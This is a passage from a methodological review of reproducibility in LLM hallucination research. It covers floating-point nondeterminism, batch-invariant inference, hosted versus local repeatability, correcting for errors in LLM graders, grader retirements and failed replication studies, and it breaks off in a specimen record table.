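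The best comparison is between the old and new answers to each question. Suppose 40 of the 500 questions newly produce a hallucination and 20 no longer do. The hallucination rate has risen by 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points. Random sampling also changes some answers, but if the model is the same, it should do so about equally often in each direction. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would then occur only about 1% of the time.

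If the split were 30 to 30, the estimated change would be zero, but the rate could still have risen or fallen by about 3 points. A study comparing two models whose rates differ by 2 points would need more anchor questions before dismissing the alarm.

If the rate has changed, or the anchor questions can't rule out a change large enough to matter, the team should report the results from before and after the shift separately. Pooling them would give an average of two systems, weighted by how many questions the team happened to ask each one. Alternatively, the team can ask all the questions again after the shift, provided the endpoint stays stable long enough for the team to finish.

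## Do open weights and fixed settings make results repeatable?

A model often gives different answers to the same question even when researchers run a downloaded copy, which a provider can't change, and use greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. If the answer does stay the same, it may not be the one users usually see.

### Why temperature 0 can give different answers

Computers store the numbers inside a language model with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Many models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example that adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

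- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the computer stores 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds to 1 again.

In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same total.

A model does a vast number of these additions for every token. The rounding errors are usually harmless, but they can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally probable. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each run. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, so one changed word can alter everything that follows.

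The order of addition depends on what other requests the server is processing. It processes several requests together in a batch to make better use of its chips. The size of the batch affects how the software divides long sums among a chip's cores, and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers.

Yuan and colleagues give a common explanation, that the cores finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, disputes this. The AI company's engineers ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip and got exactly the same result each time. A server that receives the same set of requests will also return the same answers. But a user can't control how many other people are sending requests, so the batch size varies unpredictably for the user. Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background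 Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, call the randomness that remains at a temperature setting of 0 "background temperature".

Changes in hardware and batch size can have a large effect on a test score. Yuan and colleagues ran four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on 12 setups, combining two kinds of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation across the setups of 9.15 percentage points with bfloat16 and zero with FP32. The two models that don't write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points. A long chain of reasoning has more chances for a near tie between possible next tokens, and the test is so small that one changed answer moves the score by over 3 points.

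### Fixing the order of addition

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference would not affect a hallucination rate, but differences in the claims that follow might.

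The company's solution is batch-invariant computation, which adds the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. This required new versions of normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations in a model that involve long sums. Attention was the hardest. When a model draws on 1,000 earlier tokens, ordinary software might divide the sum into four parts of 250 to keep the chip busy, and into a different number of parts under a different load. The new version fixes the part size at 256, so the sum is divided into three parts of 256 and one of 232 under any load.

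With these changes, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved attention step cut this to 42 seconds, about 62% longer than with the ordinary software.

SGLang and vLLM, two widely used free programs for running open-weight models, now offer a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests in which ordinary settings produced up to 18 different replies in 50 trials, while the deterministic mode always produced only one distinct reply. The average slowdown was about 34%. The mode is still off by default, according to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*.

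vLLM's batch-invariance feature is still in beta. Its documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, lists the models on which the developers have verified the feature, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3, and says that others may work. Researchers using another model should test the feature themselves by sending the same prompts alone and in mixed batches. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) reports that the feature's first version failed on every small model tested, but the tests did not include the model that vLLM's developers had used.

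According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, even batch invariance gives identical results only on the same hardware and the same version of the software, so a second team with different chips may still get different text. Higher precision helps. The 12 setups that Yuan and colleagues tested included different chips, and FP32 removed nearly all the variation. But storing the weights in FP32 doubles the memory they need. Yuan and colleagues released a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits and does the calculations in 32.

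### Are hosted models less repeatable than local ones?

The preprint *Same Prompt, Different Answer* (Rover, Valadares Siqueira and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,104 runs with eight models and five API providers. At temperature 0 with fixed seeds, models accessed through APIs produced identical output 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models run on the researchers' own machine.

The main tasks were to summarize the abstract of a scientific paper in three sentences and to extract five facts from it. The table gives the exact match rates for the models that did both.

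| Model | Where it ran | Extracting facts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Locally | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | Locally | 99% | 95% |
| Mistral 7B | Locally | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek Chat | API | 80% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | API | 44% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | API | 19% | 2% |
| Perplexity Sonar | API | 10% | 1% |

The supplement by Rover and colleagues defines the exact match rate as the share of abstracts for which all five replies were identical. But it also gives a rate of 0.644 for single abstracts, which makes sense only if the team used the more lenient measure of counting matching pairs of replies.

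The two groups also contain different models, which is a bigger problem. The local models all had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and nobody outside the companies can run GPT-4 or Claude locally. The requests also differed. Perplexity Sonar searches the web before it answers, so its input could change from one run to the next. The difference between 22.1% and 95.6% therefore doesn't show how much repeatability a given model loses when a company hosts it.

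Only Llama 3 8B ran both locally and through the hosting company Together AI. Rover and colleagues added more tasks in a May 2026 revision, which brought the total to 7,004 runs. In the new results, hosting alone did not make the Llama model unrepeatable. The hosted version was in the same high range as the local models, with exact match rates of at least 92% on programming, 84% on mathematics and 96% on medical abstracts.

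Rover and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the providers' systems causes the gap. That may be right, but they could not run a closed model on a simpler system, so they can't rule out differences between the models. Repeatability also depends on the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also behind an API, matched the local models on programming and mathematics but had an exact match rate of 1% when the researchers asked it to revise a summary over several turns.

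An earlier experiment with the same small Llama model suggests the opposite. For *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025) ran eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each on five models through APIs, with temperature 0 and a fixed seed. Accuracy on the same questions varied by up to 15 percentage points between runs. Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent results through Together AI but was deterministic on the researchers' own chips, where they ran it without the usual speed optimizations.

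Two teams used the same model on the same host, Together AI, and got opposite results. Their tasks and measures differed, and Atil and colleagues used a stricter test, which required all ten replies to match. Together AI may also have changed its software between the experiments, as hosts of open-weight models often do without telling users.

Atil and colleagues also found that sometimes the answer changed and sometimes only the wording did. How often each happened depended on the model and the subject. The table shows some of their results for prompts that included a few solved examples.

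| Model and task | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, finding the funniest edit of a name | 0% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 0% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B, college mathematics | 0% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 76% | 89% |

In the first row, nearly all the variation was in the wording. In the second, GPT-4o gave at least two different answers to half the questions. Its accuracy varied much less, because some answers became correct while others became wrong. The team's software extracted answers using fixed patterns, so it may have counted some changes in format as changes in the answer. Longer replies also tended to be less stable.

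### What must stay fixed in a local rerun

A researcher who controls the machine can remove most of these sources of variation, but only by recording more than the model's name and temperature. The table lists the settings that another team needs to repeat a local run exactly.

| Setting | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | A hash of the weight files, which is a short code computed from their contents | One name can cover several versions or compressed copies |
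| Tokenizer | Its version and a hash of its files | The same question becomes different tokens |
| Chat template, which adds the markers that separate user and model | The complete text that the model received, including any default system prompt | A revised template changes the input of every question |
| Precision | The number format of the weights and of the calculations | Near ties go the other way |
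| Inference software | The exact version, the launch options and whether batch invariance was on | A new version adds the numbers in a different order |
| Hardware | The type and number of chips | Two chips divide the work differently from four |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, cutoffs for unlikely tokens, repetition penalties and maximum length | Programs have different defaults |
| Seed | The seed of every request | The researcher can't repeat a sampled answer |

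*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, notes that vLLM sizes its working memory by how much memory is free when it starts. This can change the batches, and therefore the order of addition, between two runs on the same machine. The researchers recorded the exact build of vLLM. For models accessed through a hosting company, they fixed the provider and the precision, because one provider may serve the same model name at several levels of precision.

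Keeping a detailed record of each run takes little storage or time. Rover and colleagues stored the prompt, settings, output, software environment and hashes for every run. Each record took up about 4 kilobytes and added about 25 milliseconds, less than 1% of the time it took to generate the reply.

Fixing the seed can ruin an experiment. In SGLang's deterministic mode, every request uses the seed 42 unless the researcher sets another. A team that samples ten answers to a question to calculate semantic entropy would get the same answer ten times. The entropy would be zero, and the detector would not flag any answer as a hallucination. The team has to give each sample its own seed and save all the seeds.

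### Does the text have to be identical?

One objection to this effort is that researchers rarely need a model to produce identical text. A hallucination rate is an average over many answers, so it can be stable even when individual answers vary.

There is evidence that results vary little between repeated runs. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022) repeated a test of implied meaning ten times on two commercial models. One OpenAI model averaged 70.42% and 70.53% in the first two repeats, and the researchers were fairly confident that the variation wouldn't change their conclusions. A rough calculation suggests that hallucination rates also vary little. If 100 of 1,000 questions have near ties that fall either way at random, the overall hallucination rate will typically vary by about half a percentage point between greedy runs.

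Rounding errors also affect sampled answers. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four open-weight models with different batches and measured token probabilities. Probabilities between 10% and 90% shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. Fu and colleagues conclude that batching will affect text at temperatures above zero too. These shifts are less of a problem for an average over sampled answers than for greedy decoding. If the probability of the false answer "28.0" to the coke question moves between 29% and 31%, the sampled hallucination rate also moves by one point either way and still averages 30%. Under greedy decoding, an equally small shift can switch the output from one answer to another if the two leading answers are almost tied.

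The objection therefore holds for an average over many questions, if researchers have repeated the test and found the average stable, but it is weaker for claims about single questions. Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, gave 16 models 100 programming problems, five times each, at a temperature of 0.3 where the model allowed it. With one of the two prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 53.8% of its attempts but solved only 36% of the problems all five times. A hallucination study that lists the questions a model gets wrong in one run would include many that the model gets right in the next run.

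Automatic measures of similarity can also make unstable answers look stable. Rover and colleagues found that varying outputs scored above 0.97 out of 1 on BERTScore, which compares the meaning of texts. They then gave ten disagreements about the health effects of air pollution to Claude Opus 4.7, which classed five as real contradictions, three as equivalent and two as ambiguous. A high similarity score therefore doesn't rule out a contradiction, though we can't estimate how common contradictions are from ten cases chosen because they disagreed.

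Identical output also helps researchers find out why an answer changed. If a local system always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a different answer means that something in the system has changed, and the researcher can restore the settings one at a time until the old answer returns. When answers already vary between runs, finding the cause takes many runs and a statistical test. Repeatability matters most in white-box experiments, where a researcher switches off part of a model and needs to know that the intervention caused the new answer.

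### Repeatable and still misleading

A repeatable result can still give the wrong hallucination rate. In the coke example, greedy decoding never returns the false answer that users would get 30% of the time at temperature 1.

The errors may not cancel out over a whole test. Suppose a company serves a model at temperature 1, and a researcher tests the same weights with greedy decoding on 1,000 questions. The invented figures below divide the questions into three groups by how likely the model is to give each kind of reply. For simplicity, each kind of reply has only one possible wording.

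| Number of questions | Correct | False | Abstention | False answers in the greedy run | Expected false answers for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0 | 180 |
| 200 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 200 | 120 |
| 200 | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0 | 80 |
| **1,000** | | | | **200** | **380** |

The greedy run gives a hallucination rate of 20% over all questions, while users encounter 38%. With batch-invariant software, the researcher could repeat the run a hundred times and get exactly 20% each time, but the repeats would not reveal that users encounter a rate 18 points higher. On a test made up only of questions like the 200 in the second row, greedy decoding would instead overstate the rate, giving 100% rather than 60%.

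A better design samples several answers to each question at the settings users have, with a different recorded seed for each. The results are just as repeatable, because SGLang and vLLM can both repeat seeded samples. Yuan and colleagues likewise recommend sampling over several runs and reporting the average with error bars. They advise using FP32 if a team can do only one greedy run. Greedy decoding remains useful for finding which answer a model favors, as long as researchers don't present the result as the rate users experience.

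Researchers can't set the temperature on some closed models. Zhou and colleagues couldn't set it for OpenAI's o4-mini, and the same restriction applies to GPT-6 Astra and recent Claude models. Researchers have to test these models with the provider's own sampling settings, so they can't rerun a test exactly, but the hallucination rate they measure is closer to what the API's other users get.

Sampling settings are only one of the conditions that have to match. A local copy of an open-weight model might run with 16-bit weights, no system prompt and no search tool, while a commercial host serves a compressed version with its own system prompt and search tool. Results from the local copy can be exactly repeatable but may not hold for the version that the host's customers use.

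## What happens when the grader is a commercial model too?

A study that runs a downloaded model with every setting fixed still depends on a company if a commercial model labels the answers. In the detector comparison by Li and colleagues, for example, all the models that wrote the answers have open weights, but OpenAI's GPT-4o mini labeled the answers. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o mini on January 14, 2027. After that, anyone can still rerun the Llama and Qwen models, but few people outside OpenAI, if any, will be able to label the new answers with the same grader.

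For each answer, GPT-4o mini received the question, any source text, a list of acceptable answers and, where the dataset had one, a list of known wrong answers. It labeled the answer as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and gave a one-sentence reason. Li and colleagues warn that these labels are not human-certified, and that a correct answer missing from the list of acceptable answers may be mislabeled.

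Wrong labels also distort the measured performance of detectors. Suppose 40% of answers are hallucinations, and the grader correctly labels 90% of them and 95% of the correct answers. If its mistakes are unrelated to a detector's scores, a detector with a true AUROC of 80% will appear to have one of about 76%. But the mistakes may well be related to the scores. Li and colleagues trained SAPLMA and several other detectors on GPT-4o mini's labels and tested them on labels from the same grader, so a detector that had learned to reproduce the grader's errors would be scored as correct when it did so.

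Commercial models also help to write tests. A GPT-5 agent wrote the questions for AA-Omniscience, and OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026. After that, the saved questions will still work, but another team won't be able to produce a second set in the same way.

Using a commercial model to select test questions can also bias the test against that model. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) set out to collect questions for *TruthfulQA* that would lead models to repeat popular misconceptions. They tried their first questions on OpenAI's GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without this filter. Comparing GPT-3 with other models on the first group alone would be unfair to GPT-3, because the researchers had removed many of the questions it could answer.

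### Two graders that disappeared

TruthfulQA (Lin et al.) used human graders for its main results but also offered a cheaper method, GPT-judge. This is a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 22,400 answers labeled true or false. On answers from models left out of its training, it matched the human labels 90% to 96% of the time.

GPT-judge's base model, which OpenAI sold as Curie, was closed. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down Curie on January 4, 2024, along with all models that customers had trained through its old fine-tuning service. Those models included GPT-judge. OpenAI recommended davinci-002 as a substitute for Curie, but stopped accepting new training jobs for it in October 2024 and set its shutdown for September 28, 2026, so a team that had moved GPT-judge to davinci-002 would lose its grader again.

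TruthfulQA remained usable because others could train a new grader. The Allen Institute for AI built two replacements on Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model. One grades whether an answer is truthful and the other whether it is informative. Anyone can download them from Hugging Face, where the institute publishes as allenai, but the institute intends them only for TruthfulQA's fixed questions and warns that they may fail on new ones.

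In 2025, TruthfulQA's creators introduced a version that needs no grader. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* describes this version, in which the model chooses between one correct and one incorrect answer. This makes scoring easy to repeat, but a model that picks the correct answer may still write a false one when it isn't given options.

FActScore, a measure of factual accuracy in long answers, depended on two OpenAI models. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) describes how it works. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, splits a biography into short claims. Software finds relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim, and ChatGPT decides whether they support it. The score is the share of claims that are supported, so the unsupported share is a hallucination rate. OpenAI shut down its InstructGPT models on the same day as Curie, and scheduled the last versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo,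 which developers used as ChatGPT, for shutdown on October 23, 2026.

Lage and Ostermann replaced both steps of the original ChatGPT-based method with open models, using Olmo to split the text and Gemma to check the claims. They then rescored saved biographies by ten models. The ranking stayed the same, and the new scores had a correlation of over 0.99 with the original ones. But the measured share of unsupported claims in ChatGPT's biographies rose from 28% to 53%. Researchers can therefore use the new grader to reproduce rankings of models by accuracy, but its percentages aren't comparable with the original ones.

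Even the ranking depends on choosing a good replacement. Human graders found support for 58% of ChatGPT's claims and 72% of those by Perplexity's model, a gap of 13 points. On the same claims, the gap was 7 points with Gemma as the grader and only 3 with Qwen. Olmo, which was good at splitting text into claims, was the worst at checking them and overstated ChatGPT's score by 20 points.

### How grading errors change the rate

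A grader makes two kinds of error: it misses some hallucinations and flags some correct answers. Let *h* be the true hallucination rate over attempted questions, *s* the share of hallucinations that the grader catches, and *c* the share of correct answers that it clears. The reported rate is

*r* = *hs* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *c*).

If the true hallucination rate is 10%, a grader that catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers gives a measured rate of 9% + 4.5% = 13.5%. A second grader that catches the same share but wrongly flags only 2% of correct answers gives 9% + 1.8% = 10.8%. Because most answers are correct, a small change in how often the grader flags them has a large effect on the measured rate. The table shows the measured rates for both graders at other true rates.

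| True rate | Reported if the grader clears 95% | Reported if the grader clears 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.7% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 10.8% |
| 40% | 39.0% | 37.2% |

The first grader more than triples a very accurate model's rate and slightly lowers a poor model's, so the two look more alike than they are.

Solving the equation for *h* gives the correction:

*h* = (*r* − (1 − *c*)) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

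For the first grader, this gives (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.10, the true rate. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model graders and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about both the grader's error rates and the test itself.

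That uncertainty can be large. Suppose the team tests 1,000 answers and has people label a random 200 to measure the grader's errors. They find 20 hallucinations, of which the grader missed 2, and 180 correct answers, of which it flagged 9. The true share of correct answers that the grader flags could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. The corrected hallucination rate would be 12% if that share were 3%, and 5% if it were 9%.

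Lee and colleagues' formula gives a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way. Averaging the 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 4.2 points, so the grader is worth using here only if it is more accurate. A grader that marked 98% of correct answers as correct would reduce the margin to 3.4 points. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real graders. They tested seven models as judges of which of two chatbot replies people preferred, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

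The correction becomes unstable as *s* + *c* approaches 1, because the denominator approaches zero. When the sum is exactly 1, the grader flags hallucinations and correct answers equally often, a case that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rules out. With *s* and *c* both at 60%, the formula multiplies any error in the reported rate by five. It can also give impossible results. If the first grader reported 4%, less than the 5% expected from false alarms alone, the corrected rate would be −1.2%.

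A grader that misses most errors can make the error rate look much lower than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader for customer-service-style transactions that caught only about a fifth of known defects. If such a grader flags 10% of answers, the true error rate could be between 29% and 56%, depending on how often it flags good answers by mistake. On one set of conversations the grader flagged nothing, and the true rate can't be calculated from that result.

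The correction also assumes that the grader's *s* and *c* are the same on the human-labeled answers as on the rest, although the share of hallucinations can differ between the two sets, as Lee and colleagues show. This assumption is doubtful if a team measures the grader's errors on one model's short answers and applies the correction to another model's long ones.

### How often do graders agree with people?

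Commercial graders remain common in hallucination research. *CrossHallu* (2026), which studies hidden states across languages, uses GPT-4o as its grader. *HALP* (2026) uses GPT-4 to grade models that process images and text. *Listen to the Layers* (2026), which tests a way to reduce hallucinations, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, and *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) also uses a Gemini model. GPT-4o is due to shut down on the same day as GPT-4o mini, and OpenAI had scheduled the last GPT-4 versions to end in October.

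These studies compared their graders' judgments with people's, usually using Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. If people judge 95% of answers correct, a grader that marks every answer correct agrees with them 95% of the time but has a κ of 0.

| Study | Grader | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *CrossHallu* | GPT-4o | 91% of 180 answers (κ = 0.82) |
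| *HALP* | GPT-4 | 97% of cases, from a sample of 200 |
| *Listen to the Layers* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | κ was 84% of that between two people |
| *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* | Gemini | 100% when telling refusals from hallucinations; 83% (κ = 0.75) when comparing answers with a reference |

The last row suggests that agreement depends on how hard the distinction is. It also depends on the rule in the grader's prompt. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected 900 answers from three open models and compared human labels with those of seven model graders, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Two people agreed at κ = 0.81, and every automated method agreed with the human labels substantially less.

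Many of the errors came from grading faithfulness to the reference answer when the aim was to measure factual correctness. If the reference answer for coke is just "24.8", a grader told to flag anything the reference doesn't support will reject "24.8, and steelmakers burn it in blast furnaces", even though the addition is true. Valjakka and colleagues found that asking about factual correctness instead improved agreement for most pairs of grader and model. More capable graders were not always less prone to this error. The error would also inflate the hallucination rates of models that add more detail.

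A single agreement figure isn't enough to correct a hallucination rate, because the formula uses *s* and *c* separately. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of hallucinated code, reports 94% agreement on 138 answers. Its other figures imply that people found about 45 hallucinations, of which the grader caught 42, and that the grader wrongly flagged about 5 of the other 93 answers. By these counts, it is slightly better than the first grader in the table of reported rates. Its errors nearly canceled out in this sample because a third of the answers were hallucinations. If the true rate were 10%, the grader would report about 14%. Its real error rates may be higher, because the researchers settled the human labels after rechecking each disagreement with the grader.

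Human labels also contain errors, so a grader's measured error rates describe its agreement with a person rather than with the truth, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. Some disagreements arise because the person and the grader apply different scoring rules. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a person and a model grader disagreed on a fifth of 521 citation details, largely because the person gave partial credit for near matches in two fields and the grader did not. Using the person's labels instead of the grader's changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

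There is less direct evidence on whether graders favor their own family's text when they label hallucinations. *Refusing the Impossible* lists self-preference among the known biases of model graders but does not measure it separately. Valjakka and colleagues marked the cases in which Llama or Gemma graded its own answers and did not rely on them for their main conclusions. Even a modest bias could matter. Suppose two models both hallucinate 20% of the time, and one is from the grader's family. If the grader passes 95% of correct answers from both but catches 80% of its relative's hallucinations and 90% of the other model's, the measured rates will be 20% for the relative and 22% for the other model.

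AA-Omniscience is open to concerns about favoritism because its first version used a Gemini model to grade both Gemini and competing models. Comparing short answers with a reference leaves little room for favoritism, but only human labels for each model family's answers could show there was none.

### Keeping the labels checkable

The most useful safeguard is a random sample of human-labeled answers from every model in the study. It provides the error rates for the correction, shows whether the grader favors some models, and lets a later team test a replacement grader. The team should also release every answer with the grader's label, so that others can reanalyze the results after the grader is no longer available. Valjakka and colleagues published their labeled dataset, which will outlast their main grader, GPT-5 mini. OpenAI is due to shut that model down on December 11, two months after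 the paper came out.

Saved labels don't help with answers from a new model. To grade those, a team needs a grader that still runs, and an open-weight one can run for as long as someone keeps the files. The team should keep its own copy, because the files may not stay easy to get. One version of the original FActScore used Meta's first LLaMA model, and Lage and Ostermann note that its weights are no longer easy to obtain.

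The main objection to open graders is that commercial ones may be more accurate. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of replies to users with signs of psychosis, Gemini agreed with people at κ = 0.75, compared with 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. That study graded safety rather than hallucination, but accuracy matters for both. If an open grader caught 70% of hallucinations and cleared 90% of correct answers, the corrected rate in the earlier example with 200 human labels would be easier to repeat, but its margin of error would be about 8 points instead of 4.5.

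A team can run both a commercial grader and an open one on the same answers. It can use the commercial grader for the main result and publish the open grader's labels beside it. People can review the answers on which the graders disagree, and should also check some on which they agree, since both graders may make the same mistake. Adding more graders doesn't guarantee better labels. In the psychosis study, a majority vote of the three models reached κ = 0.74, no better than Gemini alone.

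Researchers who replace a grader need to run the old and new ones side by side while both are available. OpenAI's policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but the company lists October 14, 2026 as the notice date for GPT-4o mini, only three months before the shutdown. Anyone who wants to compare a new grader with GPT-4o mini, which Li and colleagues used, has until mid-January 2027.

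## Why do reruns fail, and what must a study record and release?

An exact rerun is impossible once the model is retired, but reruns often fail earlier because files are missing. Angermeir and colleagues collected 85 papers from two 2024 software-engineering conferences that used language models. Sixty-nine used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those came with code and data that looked usable. Only five of the 18 ran, and the team reproduced two of them in part and none in full. The studies covered tasks such as translating code and finding security flaws rather than hallucination, but they relied on the same kind of served API.

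### What counted as a successful rerun

Angermeir and colleagues ran each study up to 30 times, stopping early if the bill reached $500. They then estimated the range that should contain 95% of runs using the Bayesian bootstrap, which gives the observed runs random weights 10,000 times. They counted a published figure as reproducible if it fell inside that range.

Some gaps between the reported and rerun results were far too large to be chance. One paper reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of programs correctly from Python into other languages, but 15 reruns gave 45.6% to 55.3%. The paper had not named a model snapshot, so the team doing the reruns had to choose one, and nobody can now tell how much of the gap comes from that choice.

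The test is also easier to pass when results vary more between reruns. In a study of security flaws, the share of flagged code that was really vulnerable varied from 50% to 82% between reruns, so the published 75.2% passed. In a study of software that reads log files, a published score of 0.881 failed because the reruns fell between about 0.896 and 0.902.

A paper with many figures is unlikely to pass on all of them. The team checked 32 figures from the log study, and 25 passed. Even if nothing had changed, the chance of all 32 passing would be only about 19%, assuming they were independent. The fact that no paper passed in full is therefore weaker evidence of a problem than the gap of more than 20 points in the translation study.

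### Missing files and retired models

Of the 85 papers, 35 released no code or data and another 15 released too little for a rerun, so nobody could have rerun these 50 even if OpenAI had kept every model unchanged. Among the 13 papers whose materials looked usable but did not run, six lacked files. Only three used a retired model, and all three also had other problems, such as faulty code. Many papers also left out basic details. Eight did not name the model beyond a term like "ChatGPT" or "LLM", and only 29 gave the temperature.

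Badges were a poor guide to which studies would run. ACM conferences can award them to papers whose materials meet certain standards, and the "reusable" badge requires materials that are complete, documented and working. About a year after the awards, half the papers with this badge did not meet those requirements. Four had incomplete materials, three had materials that did not work and one had too little documentation. Some materials may have worked when reviewers checked them, although most had not changed since.

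Retiring a model can still affect a whole field at once. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) reports that nearly a hundred papers had used Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, when the company announced its withdrawal in March 2023. One of the five studies that Angermeir and colleagues managed to run had relied mostly on a Codex model, so they could repeat only the part that used GPT-3.5. The replication in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) needed more than 3,000 API requests, but the researchers had enough warning to run everything that involved one Claude snapshot before its deprecation date.

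### Reruns of hallucination research

The closest equivalent for hallucination is *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), an attempt to reproduce five methods that train a model to make fewer false statements. None of the five reproduced in full, even though the trained models have open weights, which no provider could change.

| Method | What reproduced | What did not | Known obstacle |
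|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | More accurate biographies | The claim that the model stays equally helpful | No released code, unreleased training components and a retired grader |
| FactAlign | The gain of the released model | The gain after retraining, which turned into a small loss | The rerun left out part of the training data |
| KnowRL | The gain of the released model | The level of reward reached in training | The learning rate in the released code made the model refuse to answer |
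| FactGRPO | Neither of its two main gains | More accurate and more detailed answers | The rerun used a tenth of the training steps |
| FAITH | Gains on two of four datasets | The published size of the gains, and any refusals | The rerun left out one of five stages |

Some of these failures come more from the rerun than from the original work. Amatya and colleagues often had less computing power than the original team, and they trained each method only once, so they can't estimate how much the results would vary between training runs. They wrote to all five original teams about discrepancies between the papers and the released files, but only one had replied by publication.

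Even a result that reproduces can mislead. In both the original paper and the rerun, the released KnowRL model scored higher than the model it was trained from on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. But the released model abstains on most of the questions, and the score is calculated only over the questions it answers, so the score rises when the model declines more often.

Grading was also inconsistent. When Amatya and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with an open-weight grader, up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA changed. For long answers, their software first extracts the claims to check, and two runs on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. Another team therefore needs the answers, the extracted claims and their labels to find out why two scores differ.

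Detectors have similar problems. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports a test of HARP, a published detector, using its released code but newly generated answers and labels. On a Qwen model, the results were within a few points of the published ones. On a Llama model, they were lower than published on every dataset, by 3.07 points on average, and the researchers could not find the cause.

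They found that the division into training and test data mattered more. HARP's code divides individual answers at random, so answers to the same question can end up in both the training and test data. Keeping all the answers to a question together lowered the detector's AUROC by 3.75 to 13.30 points. Readers couldn't see this if a study released only its answers and a final AUROC, so it must also release which answers it used for training and which for testing.

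Missing details and model updates can also affect the same rerun. *A Reproducibility Study of Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) concerns a system that looks up documents before it answers. The researchers say that updates to GPT-3.5 rule out an exact numerical match. But the original paper and code also did not explain how the system combined its two search methods, and this omission may account for part of the difference in results.

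### A specimen record

The table shows what a complete record could look like for an invented study that tests one served model on 1,000 factual questions. The last column shows whether each item supports a reanalysis, a rerun or a replication.

| Item | Specimen entry | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Requested "model-x-2026-11-02", a snapshot; every reply returned the same name | Rerun |
| Access | The provider's own API, a separate request for each question, no search tool, no memory | Rerun, replication |
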